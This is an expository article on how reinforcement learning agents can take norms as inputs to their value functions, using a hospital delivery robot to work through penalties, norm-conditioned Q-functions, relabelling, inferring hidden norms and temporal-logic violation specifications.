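# Norms as inputs to reinforcement learning value functions

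## Norms, rewards and action values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. Many such agents learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each situation, and then take the action with the highest estimate. The reward is usually for a task, such as delivering a parcel or winning a game, but a robot that moves among people must also follow norms (rules of law, ethics or custom). Its designers can pass the norm to the value function as an extra input, so that one function covers many norms, or they can train a separate value function for each norm and combine the results when the agent acts.

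### Rewards, policies and action values

The usual model of the agent's world is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that attaches a number to each such step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a set of odds over actions, for every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and the return is a discounted sum of rewards:

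G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, here a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. This keeps the sum of an endless series of rewards finite and makes the agent prefer quicker results.

The running example is a hospital delivery robot that earns a reward of 10 when it hands over a parcel and nothing before that. It can drive through a ward, which takes 2 steps, or around the ward, which takes 5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and the reward on the last step, the route through the ward is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the route around it is worth 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.561. The task does not penalize driving past the patients.

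The Q-function, Q(s, a), gives the expected discounted sum of future rewards after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows some policy, normally the best one. For the robot at its depot, Q(depot, ward) = 9 and Q(depot, around) = 6.561. The robot can compare these values and choose the higher one, ward, without a map or a plan.

It still has to get the numbers. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, analysed a method by which an agent can learn them without knowing the probabilities or rewards of the MDP in advance. The agent keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action. Whenever action a takes it from s to s′ with reward R, it corrects a single entry:

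Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) minus the old one. The learning rate α sets what fraction of this difference the agent adds to the old estimate in each update.

Suppose all entries start at zero and α = 0.5. On the robot's first trip through the ward, the entry for the first step stays at 0, since that step earns nothing and leads to a state that the table also values at 0. The last step earns 10, so its entry rises to 5. On the second trip, the first step's entry rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 5) = 2.25 and the last step's to 7.5. On the third trip, the first step's entry reaches 2.25 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25) = 4.5. The value of the delivery spreads backwards one step per trip, and the entry for the first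 step, entering the ward, approaches 9.

Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof covers only look-up tables, and they warned that the method may fail to converge correctly with other representations.

When a problem is too large for a table of action values, the agent uses function approximation. A formula with adjustable weights, often a neural network, takes a description of the state and returns an estimated value for each action. Because many states share the same weights, the agent can estimate values in states it has never visited, but correcting the estimate for one state may make the estimate for another less accurate.

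### Rules that an agent can break

A norm specifies what an agent ought to do, ought not to do or may do, and the agent can break it. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, use this to distinguish norms from ordinary constraints, since a norm defines ideal behaviour and actual behaviour may fall short of it. For example, a "no robots" sign on the ward door expresses a norm because the robot can ignore it and enter, whereas the ward's wall is a constraint because the robot cannot pass through it.

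An engineer could delete the action "enter the ward", which would make the rule impossible to break. This may be sensible for a single simple rule. But when every available action breaks some rule, a situation that Neufeld (2023) calls normative deadlock in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the engineer would have to delete every action. Rules about what to do after a breach also lose their point if no breach can happen. *Deontic Logic* (Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, 2013), a survey of the logic of obligation, treats the choice between following a norm and violating it as part of what an autonomous agent decides.

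Any prohibition can be written as an obligation, and vice versa. If O(A) means "A is obligatory", then O(not A) means "A is forbidden". *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), which studies agents that learn norms from each other's behaviour, also notes this but keeps both forms because some rules read more naturally in one of them. For example, "Don't empty the apple orchard" reads naturally as a prohibition and "Pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps" as an obligation. The deadline in the second rule also requires the agent to remember more.

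An action is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, so a weak permission adds no new rule. A strong permission is stated explicitly and is usually an exception to an obligation or prohibition. For example, the hospital may ban robots from the ward but permit them to enter with an urgent parcel. Neufeld points out that an agent cannot violate a permission, since someone who may enter a room but stays outside has done nothing wrong. For a learning agent, a permission therefore never produces a penalty of its own and can only cancel one that another norm would have produced.

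Most norms are also conditional. The notation O(A | B) means that A is obligatory when B holds. Neufeld's example is the duty to lock the door at night. The hospital's ban might likewise apply only during quiet hours, so driving through the ward would break the norm at midnight but not at noon.

Norms of these kinds regulate behaviour and are called regulative norms. A rule book may also contain constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. For example, driving at 65 km/h may count as speeding, or the corridor outside intensive care may count as part of the ward. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) defines a normative system as a set of constitutive norms, a set of regulative norms and a priority relation that settles conflicts between them. The priority relation need not be a strict ranking.

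### From a broken rule to a number

The state of an MDP may be a pair of coordinates or a camera image, while the norms refer to wards and quiet hours. A labelled MDP connects states to these terms with a labelling function, which assigns to each state (in some versions, each state and action) the set of basic facts that hold there. When the robot is in the ward at midnight, the state's labels might be "ward" and "quiet hours".

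A program can then check norms against labels. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives the example of a rule that if there is a fence, it should be white, and a constitutive rule that a red fence is not white. A state with the labels "fence" and "red fence" therefore violates the first rule, although neither label mentions white.

The check depends on accurate labels. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler grant that a ready-made labelling function would be a strong assumption in many real problems, and suggest that a separate technique such as object detection could supply it. With this approach, a robot whose detector misses the ward will register no violation there, however well it has learned the norm.

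With labels in place, a designer can write a violation specification for each norm, a formula that becomes true exactly when the agent breaks the norm. For O(A | B) the formula is simple: at some point B is true and A is not. The idea comes from an older proposal in logic, due to Alan Ross Anderson, to define obligation by way of violation. In one version that Broersen and colleagues describe, "p is obligatory" means that the absence of p counts as a violation. Reinforcement learning adds a number. Each time the agent violates norm i, it loses a penalty rᵢ from its reward:

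R′ = R − (sum of rᵢ over the norms violated at this step)

From here on the agent learns as before, with R′ in place of R.

Suppose the robot has a single norm, "do not enter the ward", and receives a penalty r when it enters on the first step. The penalty is immediate, so it is not discounted, and the value of the ward route falls from 9 to 9 − r. The route around the ward still has a value of 6.561, so the robot switches to it once r exceeds 9 − 6.561 = 2.439. At r = 2, the ward route has a value of 7 and the robot still takes it. At r = 3, that value drops to 6, so the robot goes around. If an urgent parcel activates the permission, the penalty no longer applies and the value of the ward route is 9 again.

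The threshold of 2.439 depends on the task as much as on the norm. If the reward for delivery doubles, the threshold doubles to 4.878. If the reward stays at 10 but γ rises to 0.99, the detour reduces the robot's discounted return so little that a penalty of 0.3 is enough. A designer choosing r therefore has to know something about the routes or set it higher than necessary to be safe.

Neufeld and colleagues give a reason to penalise violations rather than reward compliance. An agent complies with a conditional norm even while the norm is not in force, so a bonus for compliance can lead it to prolong its run to collect more. Suppose the robot may stand still, its run ends on delivery, and it earns 2 for every step on which it does not enter the ward. Waiting at the depot forever earns it 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + …, which comes to 20. Delivering by the long way earns it 6.561 plus five steps of bonus,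 about 14.75 in all, so the robot does better by never delivering the parcel. A penalty gives no such incentive, because a robot that stands still and breaks no rule earns nothing.

### Three possible inputs

"Giving the norm to the Q-function" can mean supplying the norm's content, its current state, or its penalty or permitted limit, and these serve different purposes.

The content is what the rule says, for example "do not enter the ward" rather than "do not enter the kitchen". The function could receive it as a code number, a logical formula or an English sentence. If the function receives no content, the rules it was trained under are built into its values. A robot that has learned under the ward ban with r = 3 will go on valuing the ward at 6 after the hospital lifts the ban, until someone retrains it. Neufeld and colleagues name the need to retrain when norms change as a weakness of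 an earlier method, the normative restraining bolt, which attaches a fixed penalty to each violation specification.

The norm state records a norm's progress, such as whether something has triggered it and whether the agent has since fulfilled or violated it. The ward ban needs no such record, because the labels at the moment of entry are enough to determine whether the robot has violated it. But suppose the robot must clean its wheels after leaving the ward and before entering the kitchen. At the kitchen door, the right action depends on whether the robot has been in the ward, which it can't determine from its position alone. Restraining bolts add the norm state to the environment state, so the Q-function takes both as input, but not the norm's content or penalties.

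The size of the penalty determines how much a violation counts. The robot faces the same rule at the same stage with r = 2 and r = 3, but it chooses opposite routes. A designer can also set a limit on violations instead of a penalty. Neufeld describes a method in which each objective has a threshold that its Q-value should stay above. If each entry into the ward scores −1, a robot with a threshold of −0.1 looks for actions that lead to an average of no more than 0.1 entries.

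An agent can use either a norm-conditioned Q-function or per-norm Q-functions. A norm-conditioned Q-function, Q(s, a; n), is a single function that takes a description n of the norms in force as an extra argument, and may take the penalty as well. A per-norm Q-function, Qᵢ(s, a), predicts future violations of norm i alone. The agent keeps one for each norm, along with an ordinary Q-function for the task, and weighs them against each other when it acts. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes a simple version of the second design, with one function for expected reward and one for the expected number of violations. Either design may also need the norm state as an input, because without it a Q-function gives the same action values at both visits to the kitchen door.

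The designs give the same action values for the robot. With the penalty at 3, the norm-conditioned function returns 6 for going through the ward and 6.561 for going around it when n contains the ban, and 9 and 6.561 when n is empty. The separate functions return 9 and 6.561 for reward and 1 and 0 for violations. Subtracting three times the violations from the reward gives the same 6 and 6.561.

They agree because the example has one norm and one decision. With more norms, their sizes differ. A table for 100 places and 4 actions has 400 entries. If n can switch each of ten norms on or off, there are 1,024 combinations and the table grows to 409,600 entries. A norm-conditioned function will therefore usually need an approximator, which the convergence proof for tables doesn't cover. However, it might give sensible values for a combination of norms, or even a norm, that was absent from training.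 Separate functions stay small and let a designer drop a norm by setting its weight to zero, but someone has to specify how to combine them, and each one predicts violations only for a particular way of behaving afterwards. The choice between the designs depends on how these advantages and disadvantages compare when norms change, unfold over time and conflict.

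## When and how a Q-function takes the norm as an argument

A norm-conditioned Q-function, Q(s, a; n), can lead to better decisions than a plain Q(s, a) only if n contains information that the agent needs and the state lacks. This depends on how the norm varies.

### When the argument matters

If the norm never changes, the input n is constant and gives the Q-function no information. A hospital with a permanent ward ban, for example, can put the penalty for breaking it in the reward and train an ordinary Q-function. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) introduced a common design for value functions that take a goal as an extra input, and notes that with a single goal the design reduces to a conventional value function.

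A norm can be hard to learn even when it never changes. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a grid world of cafés and shops with 50 arbitrary norms and trained a separate deep Q-network (a neural network used as a Q-function) on each norm for a million steps. The better of the two network types finished its task without a violation in only 12.7% of test episodes. Even for norms that depend only on which cell the agent enters, the figure was 44.4%. The tasks themselves were easy, since one of the network types completed all of them when the penalties were removed. A norm input could not have helped, because each network had only one norm to learn.

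If the state already shows which norm applies, n is redundant. Suppose the ward ban holds only at night and the robot's state includes the time. Q(s, a) can then have different values at noon and at midnight without n. However, the state has to show the norm when the robot chooses. A sign on the ward door doesn't help a robot that picks its route at the depot, out of sight of the door.

If the norm varies independently of the state, a Q-function that leaves it out averages over the norm's values. Suppose the penalty is 4, the ban is in force on half of all days, and the robot's state doesn't show which. The route through the ward is worth 9 − 4 = 5 on a day with the ban and 9 on a day without it, while the route around the ward is always worth 6.561. Q-learning updates the same table entry towards 5 on some trips and towards 9 on others, and with shrinking learning rates the entry settles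 at 7. Since 7 is more than 6.561, the robot drives through the ward every day, including the days when the hospital forbids it.

No penalty makes this robot choose correctly on both kinds of day. Raising the penalty to 6 lowers the ward route's average to (3 + 9) / 2 = 6, so the robot takes the detour every day, even when the ward is open. A robot that receives n takes the detour on days with the ban and goes through the ward on other days, for an average of (6.561 + 9) / 2 ≈ 7.78, compared with 7 for the robot without n at a penalty of 4.

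The same thing happens in larger systems. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the agent several rewards and a vector of weights, called a preference, that sets how much each reward counts. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) point out that training such an agent without the weights as an input amounts to averaging over them, and they use an agent trained this way as their example of one that a user cannot steer. In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) measured the effect in a restaurant-booking dialogue system that had to trade success against brevity. When they raised the weight on success, agents that took the weights as an input succeeded more often, while the success rate of single-objective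 agents stayed the same.

### Universal value function approximators

A universal value function approximator (UVFA) is a single function Q(s, a, g; θ), with adjustable weights θ, that estimates action values for many goals g. In Schaul and colleagues' formulation, each goal has its own reward function, so the goal changes the reward for a step but not where the step leads. Norms with penalties fit this description. For example, the ward ban lowers the robot's reward for entering the ward without changing where the robot ends up. A lock on the ward door would not fit, because it changes what happens when the robot tries to enter.

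The values have to satisfy a Bellman equation, which says that the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With a norm as an argument it becomes:

Q(s, a; n) = E[ R(s, a, s′) − Σᵢ rᵢ(n) vᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′; n) ]

Here vᵢ is 1 if the step violates norm i and 0 otherwise, and rᵢ(n) is the penalty for norm i under the description n, which is zero if the norm is not in force. E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. For each n, this is an ordinary Bellman equation. The equations for different norms are connected because one approximator has to satisfy them all with the same weights.

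The same n appears on both sides, so the equation assumes that the norms in force at this step will stay in force. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) makes the corresponding assumption about goals, which stay fixed for a whole episode. This assumption can matter when norms change during a run. Suppose the ban is in force, the robot may wait at the depot, and at each step there is an even chance that the hospital lifts the ban for good. The value of waiting until the ban is lifted, W, satisfies W = 0.9 × (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × W), so W ≈ 7.36, which is better than the detour at 6.561. A Q-function that treats the ban as permanent values one step of waiting at 0.9 × 6.561 ≈ 5.90, so the robot takes the detour. To fix this, the designer has to treat n as part of the state, with its own probabilities of changing, and write n′ instead of n in the last term.

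Schaul and colleagues compared two ways of building the approximator. The simpler one joins the descriptions of the state and the goal into one input. The other uses one network to turn the state into a short list of numbers φ(s) and a second network to turn the goal into a list ψ(g) of the same length. The estimated value is the dot product of the two lists (the sum of the products of matching entries). This structure allowed them to train in two stages. They first arranged known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and found lists whose dot products reproduce the table. They then trained the two networks to output those lists. In a small grid world, this was about ten times faster than training the whole network at once.

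In reinforcement learning the values are not known in advance, so the researchers first trained an ordinary value function for each of a limited set of goals and used those functions to fill the table. For the video game Ms. Pac-Man, with each pellet on the screen as a goal, they trained a UVFA from the value functions of 29 pellets. It produced value maps for five other pellets that resembled the maps from functions trained directly on those pellets. A designer could use the same procedure to build a norm-conditioned function from separate functions for a few sets of norms.

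They also trained a UVFA directly, by applying the Q-learning update to a random transition and a random goal. They warn that learning tends to become unstable when a function bootstraps (learns from its own estimates) and generalises over goals at the same time. Learning is sometimes more stable with a smaller learning rate, which also makes it slower, or with a more restricted formula for combining φ and ψ. With such a formula, the function generalised well in a grid world after training on about a quarter of the possible state-goal pairs, though its behaviour was not optimal.

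### Encoding the norm

The norm n must be encoded as numbers before a network can take it as input. Suppose the hospital has two norms, one banning the ward and one banning the corridor on the long route. Suppose also that only the ward ban is in force, with a penalty of 4.

| Encoding | Input in this case | What it can express beyond the training cases |
|---|---|---|
| Index of the rule set | 1 in the slot for this rule set, 0 in all others | Nothing |
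| One bit per norm | (1, 0) | New combinations of the same norms |
| Vector of penalties | (4, 0) | New combinations and new penalties for the same norms |

An index treats every set of norms as unrelated to every other, but it can still be useful when the list of sets is short and complete. Schaul and colleagues used indices for states and goals in one experiment and could estimate the value of a state for a goal even when the two had never occurred together in the data, as long as each had occurred in other pairs. However, if an index never occurred in training, the Q-function has no data from which to learn its values.

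With one bit per norm, ten norms need only ten inputs. The network can then estimate values for a combination it did not train on, but the effects of norms do not simply add up. The value of being at the depot is the value of the better route, which is 9 with no ban. The ward ban alone reduces it to 6.561, because the robot takes the detour. The corridor ban alone, also with a penalty of 4, leaves it at 9, because the robot goes through the ward anyway. A network that adds these two effects predicts 6.561 for both bans. The correct value is 5, because the robot has to break one of the bans and does better by going through the ward. A network trained only on the separate bans could therefore overestimate every action that leads to the depot.

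A vector of penalties includes the bits as a special case, since a penalty of zero switches a norm off. It also lets the hospital make a norm stricter without retraining. Estimates between the trained penalties can still be wrong. With a ward penalty of r, the depot is worth the larger of 9 − r and 6.561. A network that is correct at r = 0 and r = 4 and interpolates linearly between them predicts 7.78 at r = 2, where the correct value is 7. Linear interpolation between correct values can overestimate the best value but never underestimate it, because each policy's value falls in a straight line as the penalty rises and the best value is the highest of these lines.

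None of these encodings describes the content of a norm, so a third norm would need a new slot and new training. Later sections cover inputs that do describe it, as logical formulas or ordinary sentences. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a related design that uses the permitted amount of violation as the input.

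### Envelope Q-learning

Envelope Q-learning, the method of Yang and colleagues, is close to a Q-function that takes a vector of penalties as input. Its network takes the state and a weight vector ω and returns, for each action, one expected return per objective. For the robot, the objectives would be delivery and avoiding the ward, so the network would predict violations separately from the delivery reward. The ward route has the returns (9, −1), for a delivery value of 9 and one violation, and the detour has (6.561, 0). With a weight of 1 on delivery and 4 on avoiding the ward, the totals are 5 for the ward route and 6.561 for the detour. The weights in their experiments sum to one, so the robot's would be 0.2 and 0.8, which divides both totals by five and leaves their order unchanged.

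The name comes from the way the method computes its learning targets. An ordinary update for the weights ω looks at the next state, asks the network for action values under ω, and uses the best one. The envelope update also looks at the network's answers for other weight vectors ω′:

target = r + γ Q(s′, a\*, ω\*), where a\* and ω\* are the a′ and ω′ that maximise ω · Q(s′, a′, ω′)

Suppose the robot is one step from the depot and the penalty is 3. At this penalty, the network has a good estimate for the ward route, (9, −1), but a poor one for the detour, (2, 0), because it has had little training on the detour. An ordinary update values the depot at 9 − 3 = 6. At a penalty of 4, the network has already learned that the detour returns (6.561, 0). The envelope update scores this estimate at the penalty of 3 and uses it, because 6.561 is higher than 6. The estimate can be reused because a route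 brings the same delivery reward and the same violations whatever the penalty is.

Yang and colleagues proved that each update multiplies the largest error in the weighted totals by at most γ, so repeated updates converge to the best total for every weight vector. The proof assumes exact updates over all weight vectors. In practice, the network approximates the values and the search covers only the weight vectors in the current batch.

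Training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a weight vector ω at random for the episode.
2. At each step, take the action with the highest ω · Q(s, a, ω), or occasionally a random action.
3. Store the state, the action, the list of rewards and the next state, but not ω.
4. Draw a batch of stored transitions and, independently, a batch of weight vectors.
5. Compute a target for every pair of transition and weight vector.
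6. Adjust the network towards the targets, and return to step 2.

In step 6, training at first minimises the squared difference between the predicted and target lists. It then shifts gradually to minimising the error in the weighted total, because the researchers found the first objective hard to optimise alone.

The envelope method scored higher than the ordinary update in a weight-conditioned network of the kind Abels and colleagues had proposed. In a task with six objectives and 64 optimal outcomes, the envelope method scored 0.987 out of 1 for finding those outcomes, and the ordinary update scored 0.914. In Super Mario, with random weights on five objectives, their average scores were 321 and 163, with large variation between runs. Both methods did worse when the number of optimal outcomes rose from 32 to 128. This matters for norms because each additional norm can add to the number of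 different behaviours that are best under some setting.

### Relabelling recorded experience

Step 5 is an example of relabelling, in which the agent learns from a recorded transition as if it had been pursuing a different goal, or had been under a different norm, at the time. Suppose the robot enters the ward on its way to a delivery. The record contains the depot, the action, a delivery reward of 0, a ward violation and the next state, from which the delivery is worth 10. The robot can rescore this one record under any set of norms:

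| Norms in n | Reward for the step | Target for Q(depot, ward; n) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 |
| Ward ban, penalty 2 | −2 | 7 |
| Ward ban, penalty 4 | −4 | 5 |
| Kitchen ban, penalty 4 | 0 | 9 |

The robot thus learns about the ward ban from a trip it made when the ban was not in force. This works because the norm changes only how the step is scored, and because Q-learning can learn about one policy from data collected under another. The robot must also have stored the information needed to check the norm. If it stores only the sum of reward and penalties, it cannot separate them later, and if it stores no label for the kitchen, it cannot apply a kitchen ban. For a norm that depends on earlier events, it would also need to recompute the norm state. Relabelling does not add new experience, so a robot that has never driven into the kitchen has no kitchen violations to rescore.

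How the agent chooses the new label matters. Yang and colleagues draw new weights at random, regardless of what happened in the episode. *Hindsight Experience Replay*, the source of the idea, instead replaces the goal the agent missed with a state it reached, so that a failed attempt at one goal becomes a successful attempt at another. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to preferences, on the grounds that data collected under one preference is otherwise used only to train for that preference.

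Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested relabelling with the achieved preference and found that it usually worsened results when it changed them. They ran simulated control tasks with four algorithms, including the one that the hindsight preference paper builds on. Relabelling worsened results in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and task, by as much as four standard deviations, and improved them in one.

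A state the agent reached is a valid goal by definition, but the trade-off it happened to make may not be one that anybody would want. For example, a simulated hopping robot that falls over after a few steps has achieved a certain ratio of speed to energy use, but falling over is not a good solution for a user who wants that ratio. If the agent relabels many such episodes with the trade-offs they achieved, it trains on a narrow range of preferences and gets worse at the rest.

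Applied to norms, the method would relabel a trip through the ward as one by a robot that was allowed to be there. If the robot breaks the ban often in early training, it will rarely train on what to do when the ban holds. Bonin and colleagues also found an error in the standard formula, which sets negative returns to zero before turning them into weights. The error would be worse for norms because a negated violation count is never positive, so the relabelled penalty would always be zero.

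Correcting the formula removed most of the apparent harm in tasks with such costs. To reduce the remaining harm, the researchers blended the two labels, weighting the requested preference 0.75 and the achieved one 0.25. This brought 16 of the 19 harmed settings back to their original level. The share of preferences for which the agent fell at least 10% short of its original performance dropped from 69% to 6%. For norms, drawing n independently of the episode, as envelope Q-learning does with weights, avoids the problem.

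### Norms absent from training

How well a norm-conditioned function handles a new norm depends on how that norm relates to the ones it was trained on. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019) observe in *Universal Successor Features Approximators* that when the task description is an input, generalisation relies on the approximator's ability to interpolate.

Schaul and colleagues tested both interpolation and extrapolation to new goals. When they trained a value function on a random half of the goals in a grid world, it was useful for the other half, since every new goal had trained goals nearby. When they trained only on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and tested on goals in the fourth, it scored 24% (± 8%), where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is optimal. By analogy, a robot trained on bans in many parts of a hospital may cope with a ban on another room among them, but do poorly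 with a ban in a new wing.

*AnySafe* (2025) reports a test with a physical constraint. Its safety value function, which estimates how close the system is to a failure, takes an image of the situation to avoid as an extra input. It was compared with three functions, each trained for one fixed constraint. Given an image of a situation between two that those functions covered, it identified the new unsafe region, and none of the three did. The value estimates were ineffective when the image was encoded with the raw output of a general-purpose image network instead of an encoding trained for the purpose, because images that such a network encodes similarly may differ in safety. A norm encoding can fail in the same way. "No robots in the ward" and "no robots in the ward without a parcel" are nearly the same sentence, but a robot with a parcel needs a different route under each.

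Interpolation also fails if n has little effect on the network's output, and common performance measures can hide this. De las Heras Molins and colleagues show that an agent can ignore the preference and still score well. One standard measure, expected utility, scores each preference by the best of all the outcomes the agent produced. Suppose a robot without access to n picks a route by tossing a coin. It produces both (9, −1) and (6.561, 0), which include the best outcome for every penalty, so it gets a perfect score even though it enters the ward on half of the forbidden days. The researchers instead propose using a rank correlation to measure whether each objective's return rises with its weight. For a norm, a tester could raise the penalty step by step and check that violations fall.

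*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one explanation for why networks learn to make poor use of the input. Many methods add up the objectives before computing the network's update, so opposing signals cancel. For a robot with a penalty of 4, entering the ward is 2.439 better than the detour for delivery and 4 worse for the norm. The sum is −1.561, which is smaller in size than either signal. In the paper's measurements, 50–65% of the signal's size cancelled at every update. The paper's method keeps the objectives separate for longer, and the paper claims that it generalises directly to unseen preferences. These preferences are new weightings of objectives that were all present in training, so the claim supports using new penalties for known norms but not adding a norm with new content.

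### Norms that nobody has told the agent

So far the robot has received n from its operator. In an unfamiliar hospital, it may have to work out the norms from what it sees. The norm is then a hidden part of the state, and the robot can replace n with a belief b that assigns a probability to each possible norm or set of norms.

Suppose the robot believes with probability b that the ward ban is in force. If it has to choose a route immediately, going through the ward is worth 9 − 4b, so it goes around if b is above 0.61. The function that ignores the norm averages in the same way, but here the average changes as the robot learns more.

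Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems*, built agents that learn this way by watching others. Each agent assumes that everyone follows the same norms and chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's value under those norms. Suppose the robot starts at b = 0.5 and sees another robot take the detour. With the ban, the ward is worth 5 and the detour 6.561, so the other robot would take the detour with probability 0.83. Without the ban, the ward is worth 9, and that probability is 0.08. By Bayes' rule, the first robot's belief rises to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.08) ≈ 0.91. It now values the ward at about 5.35, less than the detour, so it takes the detour too.

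A designer might train Q(s, a; n) for known norms and average its values using b. This works for choosing a route immediately, but not for deciding whether to gather information first. Suppose b = 0.6, so that the ward is worth 6.6 and the detour 6.561, and the robot can spend one step reading the sign on the door. It will then choose correctly, so reading is worth 0.9 × (0.6 × 6.561 + 0.4 × 9) ≈ 6.78, more than either route. But the averaged function also gives 6.78 to a step spent doing nothing, because each Q(s, a; n) is calculated as if the robot will know n when it next acts. If the robot learns nothing, waiting is worth only 0.9 × 6.6 = 5.94. A function trained with b as its input can give these two actions different values.

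To avoid averaging over every set of norms, Oldenburg and Tan's agents either follow each norm whose probability is above a threshold, or draw a set of norms at random according to their belief and follow it for a while before drawing again. Random draws encourage exploration, but agents that drew a new set every ten steps often gave up on obligations that took longer to fulfil. Populations of these agents forgot all the obligations they had started with.

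The agents also learned too many norms. Five of the 68 candidate norms were in force. The agents found 83% of the real norms within 300 steps, but only 32% of the norms they accepted were real. One reason is that they updated their belief in each norm separately. Evidence for a rule about a river that is more than 30% polluted also supported a similar rule with a limit of 40%, even though one of the two was enough to explain what they saw. False norms of this kind would make a robot take unnecessary detours.

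When the operator can score the robot but not state the norm, the robot can search for the input that fits the scores. Yang and colleagues kept a trained network fixed and searched for the objective weights that scored highest on a new task. In a task of collecting fruit with different nutrients, the search put most of the weight on the right nutrient after 15 episodes. In Super Mario, after 100 episodes, it put the largest weight on the right objective in three of five cases.

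In 2026, large language models still have difficulty with hidden norms. In NormGym, a newcomer has 200 steps to infer a norm from others' behavior and public sanctions, and must then complete new tasks without breaking it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of episodes and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it succeeded in 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm. The models learned mainly from sanctions for their own violations and hardly at all from other agents' compliance. Training a small model on some norms raised its success rate on others from the same family only from 0% to 13.7%.

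### Planning with a model instead

An agent with a model of where each action is likely to lead can apply a new norm without a learned norm-conditioned value. It subtracts the penalty from the reward in the model and recomputes the action values. If the hospital bans the robot from a new wing, the robot can mark the wing on its map, add the penalty to every route that passes through it, and compare the routes. It needs no training data on that norm or any similar one, so it does not have to interpolate between norms.

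Before each action, Oldenburg and Tan's agents run several rounds of planning under the norms they currently accept, so their Q-values depend on the norms but come from fresh computation rather than from training on many norms. As a shortcut, however, the planner ignores obligations until something triggers them. When deciding whether to enter the ward, a robot with such a planner would not count the time needed to clean its wheels afterwards.

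In NormGym, a planner that received the norm completed every task without a violation. Without the norm, the same planner also completed every task but broke the norm every time, because the researchers had designed the episodes so that the shortest path was never permitted. This planner had full access to the simulator's layout and rules. A hospital robot would have to learn or guess how doors, lifts and people behave, and errors in its model would cause errors in its values under every norm. It would also have to plan again at each decision, whereas a trained Q(s, a; n) requires only one pass through the network.

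## Norms that depend on earlier events

An agent can choose badly even when its Q-function receives a complete description of a norm, because the right action may depend on what the agent has already done. The rule about cleaning the wheels between the ward and the kitchen is an example.

### Two visits to the same door

Suppose the robot stands at the kitchen door with a parcel for the kitchen. Entering takes one step and earns 10. Cleaning its wheels first takes an extra step, which reduces the value to 0.9 × 10 = 9. Entering without cleaning after a trip through the ward incurs a penalty of 4.

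| The robot's route to the door | Enter now | Clean first |
|---|---|---|
| Through the ward | 10 − 4 = 6 | 9 |
| Not through the ward | 10 | 9 |

An ordinary Q(s, a) stores one value for entering at this door, whether or not the robot has come through the ward. That value settles at 10 − 4p, where p is the share of visits that follow a trip through the ward. If p is above 0.25, the robot cleans its wheels on every visit, even when it has not been through the ward. If p is below 0.25, it never cleans them and breaks the rule whenever the rule applies.

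A Q-function that leaves out a changing ward ban averages in the same way, but the hospital controls whether that ban is in force. Here the rule applies depending on the robot's own route, so the missing record also distorts the choice of route. With a record, the door has a value of 9 after a trip through the ward and 10 otherwise, and Q-learning passes this difference back to the decision to enter the ward. Without a record, the door has a single value, so the value of the ward route doesn't reflect the cleaning it makes necessary.

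*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for tasks with several stages. An agent could take its entire history as input, but according to the paper, this makes learning much more complex in practice. Most methods instead add a small memory to the state, and for a norm this memory is the norm state.

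### Violation specifications over time

To keep a norm state, a program needs an exact definition of when the agent breaks the norm. Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) can provide one. A trace is the list of labels that the agent's run produces, step by step. LTLf adds operators about time to the usual "not", "and" and "if":

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬p | p is false |
| p ∧ q | p and q are both true |
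| p → q | if p is true, q is true |
| ◇p | p is true now or at some later step |
| □p | p is true now and at every later step |
| p U q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that |

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, use these operators for duties with a trigger β, a content α and a deadline δ. An achievement obligation is a duty to make α true at least once before δ. Its violation specification is ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)), which means that the trigger occurs at some point and α stays false from then until the deadline arrives. A maintenance obligation is a duty to keep α true at every step until δ. Its violation specification is ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)), which means that α fails at some step after the trigger and the deadline has not arrived before that step.

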